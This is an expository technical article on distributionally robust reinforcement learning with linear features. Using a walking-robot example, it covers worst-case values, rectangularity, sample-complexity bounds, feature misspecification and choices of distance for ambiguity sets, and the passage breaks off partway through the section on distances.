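# Distributionally robust reinforcement learning with linear function approximation: conservatism and sample efficiency

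## Background: decision processes, worst-case values and linear features

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning seeks a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that still works when the environment differs from the one that supplied the training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises reward in a single environment, whereas the robust version considers a set of environments around that one and maximises reward under the worst of them. Linear function approximation describes each combination of state and action by a short list of known numbers, called features, and assumes that rewards and dynamics depend linearly on them. This assumption lets researchers handle problems with far too many states to tabulate and still prove bounds on how much data the learner needs.

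The usual motive for distributionally robust reinforcement learning is the gap between simulation and reality. A robot may learn to walk in a simulator, where falls do no damage, and then fail on a real floor whose friction nobody has measured exactly. *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Xu, 2024) gives this kind of failure as one example and infectious disease control as another, because epidemic simulators leave things out and the conditions they imitate can shift over time.

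### Finite-horizon decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). A finite-horizon MDP has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a number of steps $H$ and, for each step $h$, a reward function $r_h(s,a)$ with values in $[0,1]$ and a transition kernel $P_h(\cdot\,|\,s,a)$. The kernel gives the probability distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. One run of $H$ steps is an episode. For the walking robot, the state records joint angles, speeds and whether the machine is upright, the action is a motor command, and the reward might be the distance covered in that step, scaled to $[0,1]$.

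A policy $\pi$ assigns to each step and state an action, or a probability distribution over actions. Its value function is the expected reward still to come:

$$V_h^{\pi,P}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_h+R_{h+1}+\cdots+R_H\big],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the average runs over episodes that stand in state $s$ at step $h$, with actions from $\pi$ and transitions from $P$. The Q-function $Q_h^{\pi,P}(s,a)$ is the same quantity with the first action fixed at $a$. Both lie between 0 and $H$. The Bellman equation ties them together, with $V_{H+1}=0$:

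$$Q_h^{\pi,P}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot|s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}^{\pi,P}(s')\big],\qquad V_h^{\pi,P}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot|s)}\big[Q_h^{\pi,P}(s,a)\big].$$

Backward induction, or dynamic programming, finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step and taking the maximum over actions at each step instead of the average.

Suppose the robot can use a fast gait, with a reward of 1 and a 0.1 probability of falling, or a slow gait, with a reward of 0.5 and a 0.02 probability of falling. Being upright at the next step is worth 5, and a fallen robot earns nothing more. The fast gait has a Q-value of $1+0.9\times5=5.5$ and the slow one $0.5+0.98\times5=5.4$, so the fast gait is better.

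### The worst-case value

The simulator in this story is the nominal model, with kernel $P^0$. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0)$ contains the kernels that lie within a radius $\rho$ of it, for some chosen measure of distance between probability distributions. Many authors say "uncertainty set" instead. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, took the word "ambiguity" from decision analysis, where uncertainty refers to random quantities with known probabilities and ambiguity to probabilities that are themselves unknown. The robust value of a policy is

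$$V_h^{\pi,\rho}(s)=\inf\big\{\,V_h^{\pi,P}(s)\;:\;P\in\mathcal{U}^\rho(P^0)\,\big\},$$

and the robust Q-function takes the same infimum over $Q_h^{\pi,P}(s,a)$. At $\rho=0$ this is the ordinary value in the simulator. As $\rho$ grows the set grows, and the robust value can only fall. What it offers in return is a floor: if the real environment lies in the set, the policy earns at least its robust value there. If the real environment lies outside, there is no such promise.

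Under a condition that the next part takes up, robust values obey a recursion of their own, the robust Bellman equation:

$$Q_h^{\pi,\rho}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\inf_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}\big[V_{h+1}^{\pi,\rho}(s')\big],$$

where $q$ ranges over the next-state distributions that the set allows at $(s,a)$. For the best robust policy one again takes the maximum over actions. A common way to picture this is a game in which the decision maker picks a policy and an imaginary adversary, who has seen it, picks the kernel.

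Suppose the robot's engineers believe that on a polished floor the fast gait could fail with a probability of up to 0.3 and the slow gait up to 0.05. If the value of being upright is still 5, the worst-case value is $1+0.7\times5=4.5$ for the fast gait and $0.5+0.95\times5=5.25$ for the slow gait, so the robot should now slow down. This change depends on more than the size of the set. If the engineers had instead raised both failure probabilities by 0.2, the fast gait would still have had the higher worst-case value, 4.5 against 4.4, and the added pessimism would have lowered the predicted value without affecting the choice of gait.

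### When backward induction survives

The robust Bellman equation has to be proved, and it does not hold for every ambiguity set. The robust value is the smallest expected total reward under any single kernel in the set, where a kernel covers all steps and states. The recursion instead solves a separate minimization at each step and state. The two agree only if the separate solutions can be combined into one member of the ambiguity set. Rectangularity guarantees this, roughly by requiring that the choice made for one part of the model not restrict the choice for another. Without it, the sum of the separate minima can be lower than the minimum of the sum, so the recursion can understate the robust value.

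Iyengar illustrated the problem with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and then shows its colour. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is red is worth 1/3 whatever the mix. But the recursion lets the adversary choose the mix twice. At the announcement, the adversary chooses no blue balls, so the probability of "not green" is only 1/3. When the colour is shown, the adversary chooses 60 blue balls, so a ball known not to be green is red with probability 1/3. The recursion therefore values the bet at 1/9, the product of these probabilities.

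Taking the worst case separately in each state can also understate the value a decision maker can guarantee. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 governs two states. In the first, the sensible action earns $1-p$ on average. In the second, the decision maker can take 0 for certain or a gamble that earns $2p-1$ on average. Taken separately, the worst cases are $p=1$ in the first state and $p=0$ in the second, and the guaranteed value is 0 in both. But $p$ is the same in both states, so these worst cases cannot occur together. A decision maker who starts in either state with equal probability, and takes the gamble half the time in the second, earns exactly 1/4 on average for every $p$.

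Without the condition, computing the true worst case is intractable in general. Grand-Clément proves that even evaluating a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so a fast general method would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which nobody expects them. The proof encodes the search for a route through a network that visits every node once. The adversary delays arrival at the one rewarding node for as long as possible, and the delay reaches its theoretical limit exactly when such a route exists.

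Early work in the field largely concerned this condition. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, posed the max-min problem and solved it with variants of policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm. They also gave a Bayesian treatment. Iyengar later objected that this line of work did not explain how to construct the uncertainty set, and that solving the robust problem took at least an order of magnitude more computation than solving the ordinary one. Two papers from 2005 largely answered both objections. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, built the sets from likelihood regions and entropy bounds, and showed that the robust recursion then takes almost the same amount of computation as the classical one. Iyengar (2005), the journal version of the 2002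 report, made rectangularity explicit and proved that the recursion yields the robust value, a step that, according to the report, was missing from an earlier draft by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

In Iyengar's experiments on random problems with 500 states, ordinary and robust value iteration both needed about 150 iterations, but the robust version took a little under twice as long. On random stopping problems with 100 or 200 states, where the only decision is when to quit, the robust policy for a 95% confidence set had a nominal value roughly 15% lower than the ordinary policy's, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. Three simulation runs are weak evidence for such a favorable trade-off, and Iyengar called the results preliminary.

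In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) studied how far rectangularity can be relaxed in infinite-horizon discounted problems. They found that the recursion is exact for every reward function only if the adversary chooses separately for each state or each state-action pair. When the reward does not depend on the next state, as with $r_h(s,a)$, the recursion is also exact for sets built from shared factors, the kind that linear models use. For the finite-horizon linear case, Liu and Xu proved the robust Bellman equation directly, along with the existence of a deterministic optimal robust policy, and remarked that earlier authors had used both facts without proof. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses the same definitions and equation.

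### Linear features

None of this yet helps with large state spaces. If a learner treats every state as unrelated to the others, the amount of data it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of states. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so the learner needs some structure that connects them.

In a linear MDP the structure is a known feature map $\phi(s,a)$ with $d$ coordinates. The robust literature uses this version:

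$$P_h^0(\cdot\,|\,s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_{h,i}^0(\cdot),\qquad r_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle,\qquad \phi_i(s,a)\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)=1.$$

Each $\mu_{h,i}^0$ is an unknown probability distribution over next states, called a factor distribution. At state $s$ and action $a$, factor $i$ is chosen with probability $\phi_i(s,a)$, and the next state is then drawn from $\mu_{h,i}^0$. The state and action affect only the probabilities of choosing each factor. The tabular setting is the special case with one factor for each state-action pair and $d=|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$, but the assumption is useful only when $d$ is much smaller than $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$.

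*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which set the pattern for this literature, uses weaker assumptions. Its factors may be signed measures, and its features may be negative. The stronger assumptions matter for robustness because a minimum over each factor separately can pass through the weighted sum only if the weights are non-negative. Liu and Xu say that normalisation can secure the extra conditions on the features. This is a little optimistic, because rescaling fixes the sum but not the signs, and some kernels that need only $d$ signed factors need more than $d$ when features and factors must all be non-negative.

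Almost everything in the theory rests on one short calculation. Take any bounded function $f$ of the next state. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h^0(\cdot|s,a)}[f(s')]=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\mu_{h,i}^0}[f(s')]=\langle\phi(s,a),w_f\rangle .$$

The vector $w_f$ lists the average of $f$ under each factor. It has $d$ entries regardless of the number of states, and it does not depend on $s$ or $a$. The factors may be arbitrarily complex, but the learner does not have to estimate them. Setting $f=V_{h+1}$ shows that the Q-function of every policy in the nominal model is linear in $\phi$. Since $f$ is arbitrary, the same calculation applies to the clipped or otherwise transformed value functions used to compute a worst case.

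The vector $w_f$ is then a regression coefficient. Given $n$ observed transitions $(s_\tau,a_\tau,s'_\tau)$ at step $h$, write $\phi_\tau=\phi(s_\tau,a_\tau)$ and regress $f(s'_\tau)$ on $\phi_\tau$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on large coefficients:

$$\hat w_f=\Lambda^{-1}\sum_{\tau=1}^{n}\phi_\tau f(s'_\tau),\qquad \Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_{\tau=1}^{n}\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top .$$

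The penalty keeps $\Lambda$ invertible when data are scarce. The prediction error at $(s,a)$ is at most about $\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$ for a suitable constant $\beta$. Jin and colleagues suggest interpreting $m=1/(\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi)$ as the effective number of samples in the direction $\phi$, so the bound is $\beta/\sqrt m$. In the tabular case, $m$ is the number of visits to the pair plus $\lambda$.

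The robot example fits this with $d=2$. Let the first factor be "still upright" and the second "fallen", with features $(0.9,0.1)$ for the fast gait and $(0.98,0.02)$ for the slow one. Both gaits share the same two unknown averages, which are 5 and 0 when $f$ is the value used above, so experience with one gait informs predictions about the other. But coverage depends on which directions in feature space the data include, as well as on the amount of data. If every recorded step used the fast gait, the data would determine only the combination $0.9w_1+0.1w_2$, and the penalty term would determine the rest.

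In practice $f$ is an estimate of the next step's value function, and the algorithm often computes it from the same data it uses for the regression. The proofs therefore have to control the error for every value function the algorithm might produce, which adds powers of $d$ to many bounds. Linearity is also an idealisation. When the kernel is only within total variation distance $\zeta$ of a linear one, Jin and colleagues show that their algorithm's loss includes an extra term proportional to $\zeta dH$ per step, which more data does not remove.

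### Measuring the cost of learning

The yardstick for a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is its suboptimality, the gap in robust value to the best robust policy from the starting state:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=V_1^{\star,\rho}(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\pi,\rho}(s_1),\qquad V_1^{\star,\rho}(s_1)=\sup_{\pi}V_1^{\pi,\rho}(s_1).$$

Here each of the two policies is evaluated under its own worst kernel, and the two kernels may differ. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold $\varepsilon$. A sample is a single transition or an episode, depending on the setting, and $K$ is the number of episodes. Total reward ranges from 0 to $H$, so $\varepsilon = 1$ is a loose target when $H=5$ and a demanding one when $H=500$.

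A learner can get its data in three ways. In the easiest setting, it can query a simulator at will for a next state from any state and action. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, recommend studying this idealised case as a benchmark for the others, even where no such simulator exists. In the offline setting, the learner has a fixed log produced by some other policy and cannot collect more data to fill its gaps. In the online setting, the learner acts over a series of episodes and must reach informative states through its own actions. In all three settings, the data come only from the nominal model $P^0$, so a robust learner never sees a transition from the worst-case kernel and has to infer that kernel's effect from nominal samples.

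Theorems about online learning usually bound the regret, which is the sum of the suboptimalities of the policies used in episodes $1$ to $K$, or its average over episodes. If every episode begins in the same state, a bound on the average also gives a bound on sample complexity, because a policy chosen uniformly at random from the $K$ policies has expected suboptimality equal to that average.

An upper bound limits the suboptimality of a particular algorithm on every problem that meets the assumptions. A lower bound is a level of suboptimality that every algorithm must reach or exceed on some problem in the class. When the two match up to constants and logarithms, the algorithm is minimax optimal. For non-robust linear MDPs, Jin and colleagues proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ over $T=KH$ steps in 2019. Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning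 with Linear Function Approximation*, improved it to the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors, after other researchers had found and repaired a flaw in the first version of their proof.

Most of the bounds have the form $C/\sqrt K$, where $C$ collects the dependence on $d$, $H$ and sometimes $\rho$. Setting $C/\sqrt K=\varepsilon$ and solving for $K$ gives

$$K=\frac{C^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Every factor in $C$ is therefore squared in the number of episodes $K$. For ambiguity sets in total variation distance, Liu and Xu proved in 2024 that the average suboptimality is of order $\sqrt{d^4H^4/K}$, so $C=d^2H^2$. With $d=10$, $H=20$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this gives $C=40{,}000$ and $K=1.6$ billion, leaving out constants and logarithms. This is an upper bound for the hardest problem in the class and a poor forecast for any particular robot, but it shows why researchers try to remove even a single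 power of $d$. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) has a bound for the same kind of set with $C=dH^2\min\{H,1/\rho\}$. For the same $d$, $H$ and $\varepsilon$, $K$ is then 64 million at $\rho=0.5$ and 1.6 billion at $\rho=0.1$, and halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples either figure.

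## Deciding what the model may be wrong about

Suppose the robot trains well in simulation but keeps falling on a real floor. The real floor may be slicker than the simulated one. The simulator may be accurate, but with too few runs to estimate the risk of a fall. Or the features may omit something that matters, such as whether the floor is wet. People call all three errors misspecification, but a designer who mistakes one for another will either collect data that cannot help or accept pessimism that doesn't protect against the actual error.

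### Three errors under one name

Deployment shift means that the policy will run under a kernel $P^{\mathrm{dep}}$ that differs from the nominal kernel $P^0$. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists typical causes for a mobile robot: sensor noise, action delay, friction and mass that differ from the simulator's settings, and changes in terrain, weather and lighting. To model this shift with an ambiguity set, we assume that $D(P^{\mathrm{dep}},P^0)\le\rho$ for some distance $D$ that applies to each state-action pair or each factor. More simulator episodes improve the estimate of $P^0$ but give no information about its distance from $P^{\mathrm{dep}}$, so $\rho$ has to come from engineering knowledge or deployment data.

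The designer's knowledge should also determine what the uncertainty set varies. In *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Liu and Xu (2025) study a case where the designer knows several candidate transition kernels and is unsure only of the weights that mix them. Their set varies only the weights, so it excludes many impossible transitions that a ball around each state-action distribution would include. This approach requires the candidate kernels themselves to be right.

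Estimation error is the gap between an average computed from data and the same average under $P^0$. For ridge regression, the confidence bound $\beta/\sqrt m$ from the previous section limits this error. The bound applies to averages of value functions, not to the kernel itself. Jin and colleagues point out that no finite sample is enough to establish that an estimated kernel is close to the true one in TV distance when the factors are arbitrary distributions over infinitely many states.

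More data reduce this error only for the states and actions they cover. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of a machine that wears out over ten states. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even a very long log contains little data on running a badly worn machine, and another year of records from the same operator would barely help.

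Deployment shift and estimation error are easy to confuse because a set of kernels can represent either. Nilim and El Ghaoui built their likelihood regions from data, and such a set should shrink as the data accumulate, whereas a set meant to cover a deployment shift, such as a slippery floor, should not. In *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Xu (2024) handle the two separately, with a fixed TV radius $\rho$ for deployment shift and a penalty for limited data. Their suboptimality bound, of order $dH\min\{1/\rho,H\}/\sqrt K$ when the log covers the feature space well, goes to zero as $K$ grows. The learned policy then approaches the best robust policy for that $\rho$, which may still differ from the best policy for the simulator.

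Feature error means that no choice of factor distributions reproduces $P^0$ through the given features. The tool is an approximation-error term in the theorem, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Panaganti and colleagues have all three errors in one analysis: a TV radius $\rho$, a sample size $N$, and a constant $\varepsilon_c$ for the function class $\mathcal F$ that the learner fits. Writing $\mathcal T$ for the robust Bellman operator, which turns a guess at the Q-function into the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation, they assume

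$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\inf_{f'\in\mathcal F}\;\|f'-\mathcal Tf\|_{2,\mu}^2\le\varepsilon_c ,$$

where the norm averages squared error over the data distribution $\mu$. Since $\mathcal T$ depends on the ambiguity set, so does $\varepsilon_c$. Features that are good enough for the nominal problem can therefore be inadequate for a robust version of it.

### Approximately linear decision processes

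For linear models there is a standard way to quantify feature error. An MDP is $\zeta$-approximately linear if, at every step $h$, there are factors $\mu_{h,i}$ and a vector $\theta_h$ such that for all $s$ and $a$

$$\mathrm{TV}\Big(P_h^0(\cdot\,|\,s,a),\;\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_{h,i}\Big)\le\zeta,\qquad |r_h(s,a)-\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle|\le\zeta .$$

Jin and colleagues, who introduced the definition, allow the factors to be signed measures. Here they are probability distributions, so that the approximating kernel $P^\phi$ is a valid transition kernel. At $\zeta=0$ the process is a linear MDP.

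For example, suppose the robot's fast gait has features $(0.9,0.1)$ on every floor, but the robot falls with probability 0.05 on a dry floor and 0.15 on a wet one. Any linear kernel has to assign both floors the same fall probability. The best choice is 0.1, which is off by 0.05 on each, so $\zeta=0.05$.

How much can an error of this size change the value of a policy? Take two kernels $P$ and $\tilde P$ that are within TV distance $\zeta$ at every step, state and action, with the same rewards, and fix a policy $\pi$. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

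$$V_h^{\pi,P}(s)-V_h^{\pi,\tilde P}(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_h}\Big[\big(\mathbb E_{P}-\mathbb E_{\tilde P}\big)V_{h+1}^{\pi,P}+\mathbb E_{\tilde P}\big(V_{h+1}^{\pi,P}-V_{h+1}^{\pi,\tilde P}\big)\Big],$$

where the inner averages are over the next state. Turning one next-state distribution into the other moves at most $\zeta$ of probability. Values at step $h+1$ lie between 0 and $H-h$, so the move changes the average by at most $\zeta(H-h)$. The remaining term is at most the largest gap at the next step. If $D_h$ is the largest gap at step $h$, then

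$$D_h\le\zeta(H-h)+D_{h+1},\quad D_{H+1}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_1\le\zeta\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h)=\frac{\zeta H(H-1)}{2}.$$

An error of up to $\zeta$ in the rewards adds at most $\zeta H$.

This is a finite-horizon form of what reinforcement learning researchers call the simulation lemma. It is loose for large $\zeta$, because the recursion can charge for the same lost probability several times. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track instead how much the two state distributions still overlap. At least a share $1-\zeta$ of the overlap survives each step, which leads to the bound

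$$H-\frac{1-(1-\zeta)^H}{\zeta}.$$

A pair of kernels attains the tighter bound. In one, the robot never falls and earns 1 per step. In the other, it falls with probability $\zeta$ at each step and earns nothing afterwards. For $H=20$ and $\zeta=0.01$, the simpler bound is 1.90 and the tighter one is 1.79, so the simpler one is adequate. At $\zeta=0.1$, they are 19 and 11.2, out of a maximum of 20.

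Lobel and Parr also show that a policy that is optimal in the approximate model falls short of the optimal value in the true model by at most twice the one-policy bound. If the designer knew the closest linear kernel, planning with it would lose at most $\zeta H(H-1)$ in value, apart from reward error.

### What feature error costs a learner

Regression may not find the closest linear kernel. Suppose 80% of the fast-gait records come from dry floors. Least squares then converges to a fall probability of $0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.15=0.07$ on both floors, which is off by 0.08 on the wet floor even though $\zeta$ is only 0.05. With a different mix of floors, the estimate would converge to a different value. More data reduces the variance of the estimate but not its dependence on the mix.

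This is why the bound that Jin and colleagues proved keeps the loss of order $\zeta dH$ per step mentioned earlier. Their algorithm explores by adding a bonus $\beta/\sqrt m$ to its value estimates. With feature error, the multiplier in episode $k$ has to include an extra term of order $\zeta H\sqrt{kd}$, because systematic errors in $k$ samples can all point the same way. Over $K$ episodes the average of $1/\sqrt m$ is at most about $\sqrt{d/K}$. Multiplying the two leaves no $K$ in the result. Over $T$ steps the regret is

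$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{d^3H^3T}+\zeta dHT\big),$$

where the tilde hides logarithms. When every episode starts in the same state, the learner can reach suboptimality $\varepsilon+\tilde O(\zeta dH^2)$, and no number of episodes brings the guarantee below the second part.

*Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Vial, Parulekar and colleagues, 2021) reduces that part from $\zeta dH^2$ to $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^2$ per episode, up to logarithms. Its algorithm also does not need $\zeta$ as an input, which Jin and colleagues' bonus requires and a designer rarely knows. It runs a series of learners with thresholds $1/2, 1/4, 1/8, \ldots$ Each learner explores until its statistical uncertainty is below its threshold, then discards actions that look worse than the best by more than about that amount. With a single threshold set far above $\zeta$, the learner would stop too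 early, and with one set far below, it would waste episodes trying to resolve differences that the features cannot express.

For $d=10$, $H=20$ and $\zeta=0.001$, the permanent loss is 4 in Jin and colleagues' bound and 1.3 in the later one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Planning with the closest linear kernel would lose at most 0.38. At $\zeta=0.01$, the losses in the two bounds rise to 40 and 13. The largest possible total reward is 20, so the first bound guarantees nothing and the second almost nothing.

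The power of $d$ can hardly be improved. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt d\,\zeta K$ for linear bandits, which are one-step problems with linear rewards, so every algorithm has regret of at least this order on some problems. The lower bound does not settle the power of $H$. Regret bounds in work from 2026 still include a term that grows linearly with the number of episodes. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies problems whose randomness does not depend on the learner's actions, which removes much of the need to explore, but the regret still includes a feature-error term proportional to $K$ that the paper describes as unavoidable in general. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) adds explicit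 error terms to the exploration bonuses, and its main algorithms take the size of the error as a known input.

Assuming more than a uniform bound on the error can avoid this problem. Suppose the best action in every state beats every worse one by at least $\Delta$. An error much smaller than $\Delta$ cannot change which action looks best, and a learner that has identified the best actions stops losing reward. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* to prove a total regret bound of order $d^3H^5/\Delta$ that does not grow with $K$, provided $\zeta$ is below about $\Delta/(\sqrt d\,H^2)$. This condition is severe, requiring $\zeta$ below roughly 0.00008 when $d=10$, $H=20$ and $\Delta=0.1$. A continuous state space also usually contains states where two actions are arbitrarily close in value, so no positive $\Delta$ exists.

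For bandits, *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) relaxes the requirement by letting the permitted error grow with an action's distance from the best one. The linear model may be badly wrong about poor actions, as long as it is exact at the optimum. In *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Yang (2023) instead require the error $\zeta$ to be small only on average over the states that a policy visits, so the features may fail completely in rarely visited states. The regret is $(\sqrt K+\zeta K)$ times a polynomial in $d$ and $H$, and a version of the algorithm works without knowing $\zeta$. The regret still has a term linear in $K$, but the average error $\zeta$ may be far smaller than the worst-case error over all states.

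Weakening the assumption too far can greatly increase the number of samples needed. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Du and colleagues that covers a learner who knows only that value functions, and not transitions, are close to linear. An approximation error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$ can then force the learner to take on the order of $2^H$ samples, even if it can query a simulator freely.

All of these results concern ordinary, non-robust learning. The robust theorems of Liu and Xu assume that the nominal kernel is exactly linear.

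### Whether an ambiguity set can absorb feature error

A slightly larger ambiguity set may also cover errors in the features, depending on the set's shape.

A $d$-rectangular set allows, at each state-action pair, the distributions

$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i\;:\;D(\mu_i,\mu_{h,i}^0)\le\rho\ \text{ for every } i\Big\},$$

with the same perturbed factors available everywhere. For any fixed choice of factors the resulting kernel is linear in $\phi$. Raising $\rho$ admits more factors but leaves $\phi$ alone, so a kernel outside the span of the features stays outside at every radius. In the robot example, the dry and wet floors have identical features. The set contains kernels in which the fast gait fails with probability 0.15 on both floors, but none in which it fails with 0.05 on one and 0.15 on the other. The same argument applies to deployment shift: if the real floor differs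 from the simulator in a way that the features do not register, the real kernel is not in the set.

A kernel outside the set can still be milder than the set's worst case. Let the two factors be "upright" and "fallen", as before, with 5 the value of being upright at the next step. At a TV radius of 0.06, the adversary can move 0.06 of the upright factor's probability to "fallen", and the fast gait then leads to a fall with probability $0.1+0.9\times0.06=0.154$. This is higher than the probability on either real floor, so the robust value happens to be a valid lower bound for this step. But we know that 0.06 is enough only because we know about the wet floor, and the general guarantee no longer applies because it requires the real kernel to be in the set.

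The larger radius also does not correct the policy. On a wet floor, the true value of the fast gait is $1+0.85\times5=5.25$, against 5.4 for the slow one. On a dry floor the fast gait is worth 5.75, so the right policy is to slow down only on wet floors. With the next-step value held at 5, the $d$-rectangular worst-case values are $1+4.5(1-\rho)$ for the fast gait and $0.5+4.9(1-\rho)$ for the slow one. The fast gait therefore has the higher worst-case value on both floors for every $\rho$ between 0 and 1.

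A TV ball around each state-action distribution is better at containing $P^0$. If the ball is centred at $P^\phi$ and its radius is at least $\zeta$, it contains $P^0$ by the definition of $\zeta$. By the triangle inequality, a ball of radius $\rho+\zeta$ also contains every kernel within $\rho$ of $P^0$, so one set can cover both deployment shift and feature error. In practice the centre comes from regression, so the radius must be at least the distance from that centre to $P^0$, which was 0.08 rather than 0.05 in the example with mostly dry floors.

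The robust Q-function is no longer linear. Suppose $\rho=0.1$ and $\phi_1$ is the weight on the upright factor. The adversary moves 0.1 of probability from "upright" to "fallen", or all the probability on "upright" if that is less than 0.1, so the worst-case average is $5\max\{\phi_1-0.1,\,0\}$. This equals 0, 0 and 0.5 at $\phi_1=0$, $0.1$ and $0.2$, but a linear function with the same values at $0$ and $0.2$ would equal 0.25 at $0.1$. A $d$-rectangular set of the same radius gives $4.5\,\phi_1$, which is linear. The general proof belongs in the discussion of the set's shape.

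For any next-step value function $V$, the worst case over the ball lies between $\mathbb E_{P^\phi}[V]-\rho(H-h)$ and $\mathbb E_{P^\phi}[V]$. Both bounds are linear in the features, because the features sum to one and so constants are linear. With linear rewards, the robust Q-function is therefore within $\rho(H-h)/2$ of a linear function. Without the ball, the Q-function under the true kernel was within $\zeta(H-h)$ of a linear function. Since $\rho$ must be at least $\zeta$, using the ball to cover the kernel's feature error may introduce an error of the same order in the value function.

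A learner restricted to linear value functions then has to project each robust backup onto that class. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, note that the projected operator need not be a contraction, so repeating the step need not converge. The alternative is a richer function class, which has its own approximation errors. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* includes such an error term, $\varepsilon^{\mathrm{dual}}$, for the auxiliary functions that compute the worst case. Its regret bound adds this term once for all $K$ episodes, which looks too small because non-robust results add approximation error in every episode. The sample-complexity results set the term to zero, so they do not resolve the issue.

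Even where the ball works, it provides a guarantee but not a better policy. With centre 0.1 and radius 0.05, the worst-case values on both wet and dry floors are 5.25 for the fast gait and 5.15 for the slow one, so the robot still uses the fast gait on the wet floor. A feature that records whether the floor is wet would fix this.

### Matching the tool to the error

| What may be wrong | Tool | Does more nominal data remove it? | What else helps |
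|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment dynamics differ, in ways the features can express | $d$-rectangular ambiguity set of radius $\rho$ | No | Data or expert knowledge about deployment, to set $\rho$ |
| Deployment dynamics differ, in ways the features cannot express | Ball around each state-action distribution, with a nonlinear value function | No | Features that register the change |
| The nominal model comes from limited data | Confidence bound of order $\beta/\sqrt m$ | Yes, in the directions the data cover | Data from a policy that tries the neglected actions |
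| The features cannot represent the nominal dynamics | Approximation-error term in $\zeta$, or a ball wide enough to include the true kernel | No | Better features |

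## Choosing a distance and computing the worst case

The worst cases so far have almost all used TV distance, and that choice needs justifying. The distance determines which distributions the ambiguity set contains, how to compute the worst of them, and whether a small regression error causes only a small error in the worst-case value. A single next-state distribution $P^0$ is enough to show all of this. In a $d$-rectangular set, the same calculation is done once for each factor distribution.

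### Three distances and one example

For a candidate distribution $P$, the three usual measures are

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|P(s')-P^0(s')\big|,\qquad D_{\chi^2}=\sum_{s'}P^0(s')\Big(\frac{P(s')}{P^0(s')}-1\Big)^2,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{s'}P(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{P^0(s')},$$

and a ball of radius $\rho$ contains every $P$ with $D(P,P^0)\le\rho$. TV distance is the amount of probability that has to move. The chi-square divergence averages the squared relative change in each probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $P/P^0$, with $P$ supplying the weights. Tang, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, treat all three as members of one family, the f-divergences, which average a convex function of that ratio under $P^0$.

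Suppose that after its next step the robot has fallen, is off balance, or is walking steadily. These outcomes have values 0, 4 and 10, with nominal probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the mean is $0.4\times4+0.5\times10=6.6$.

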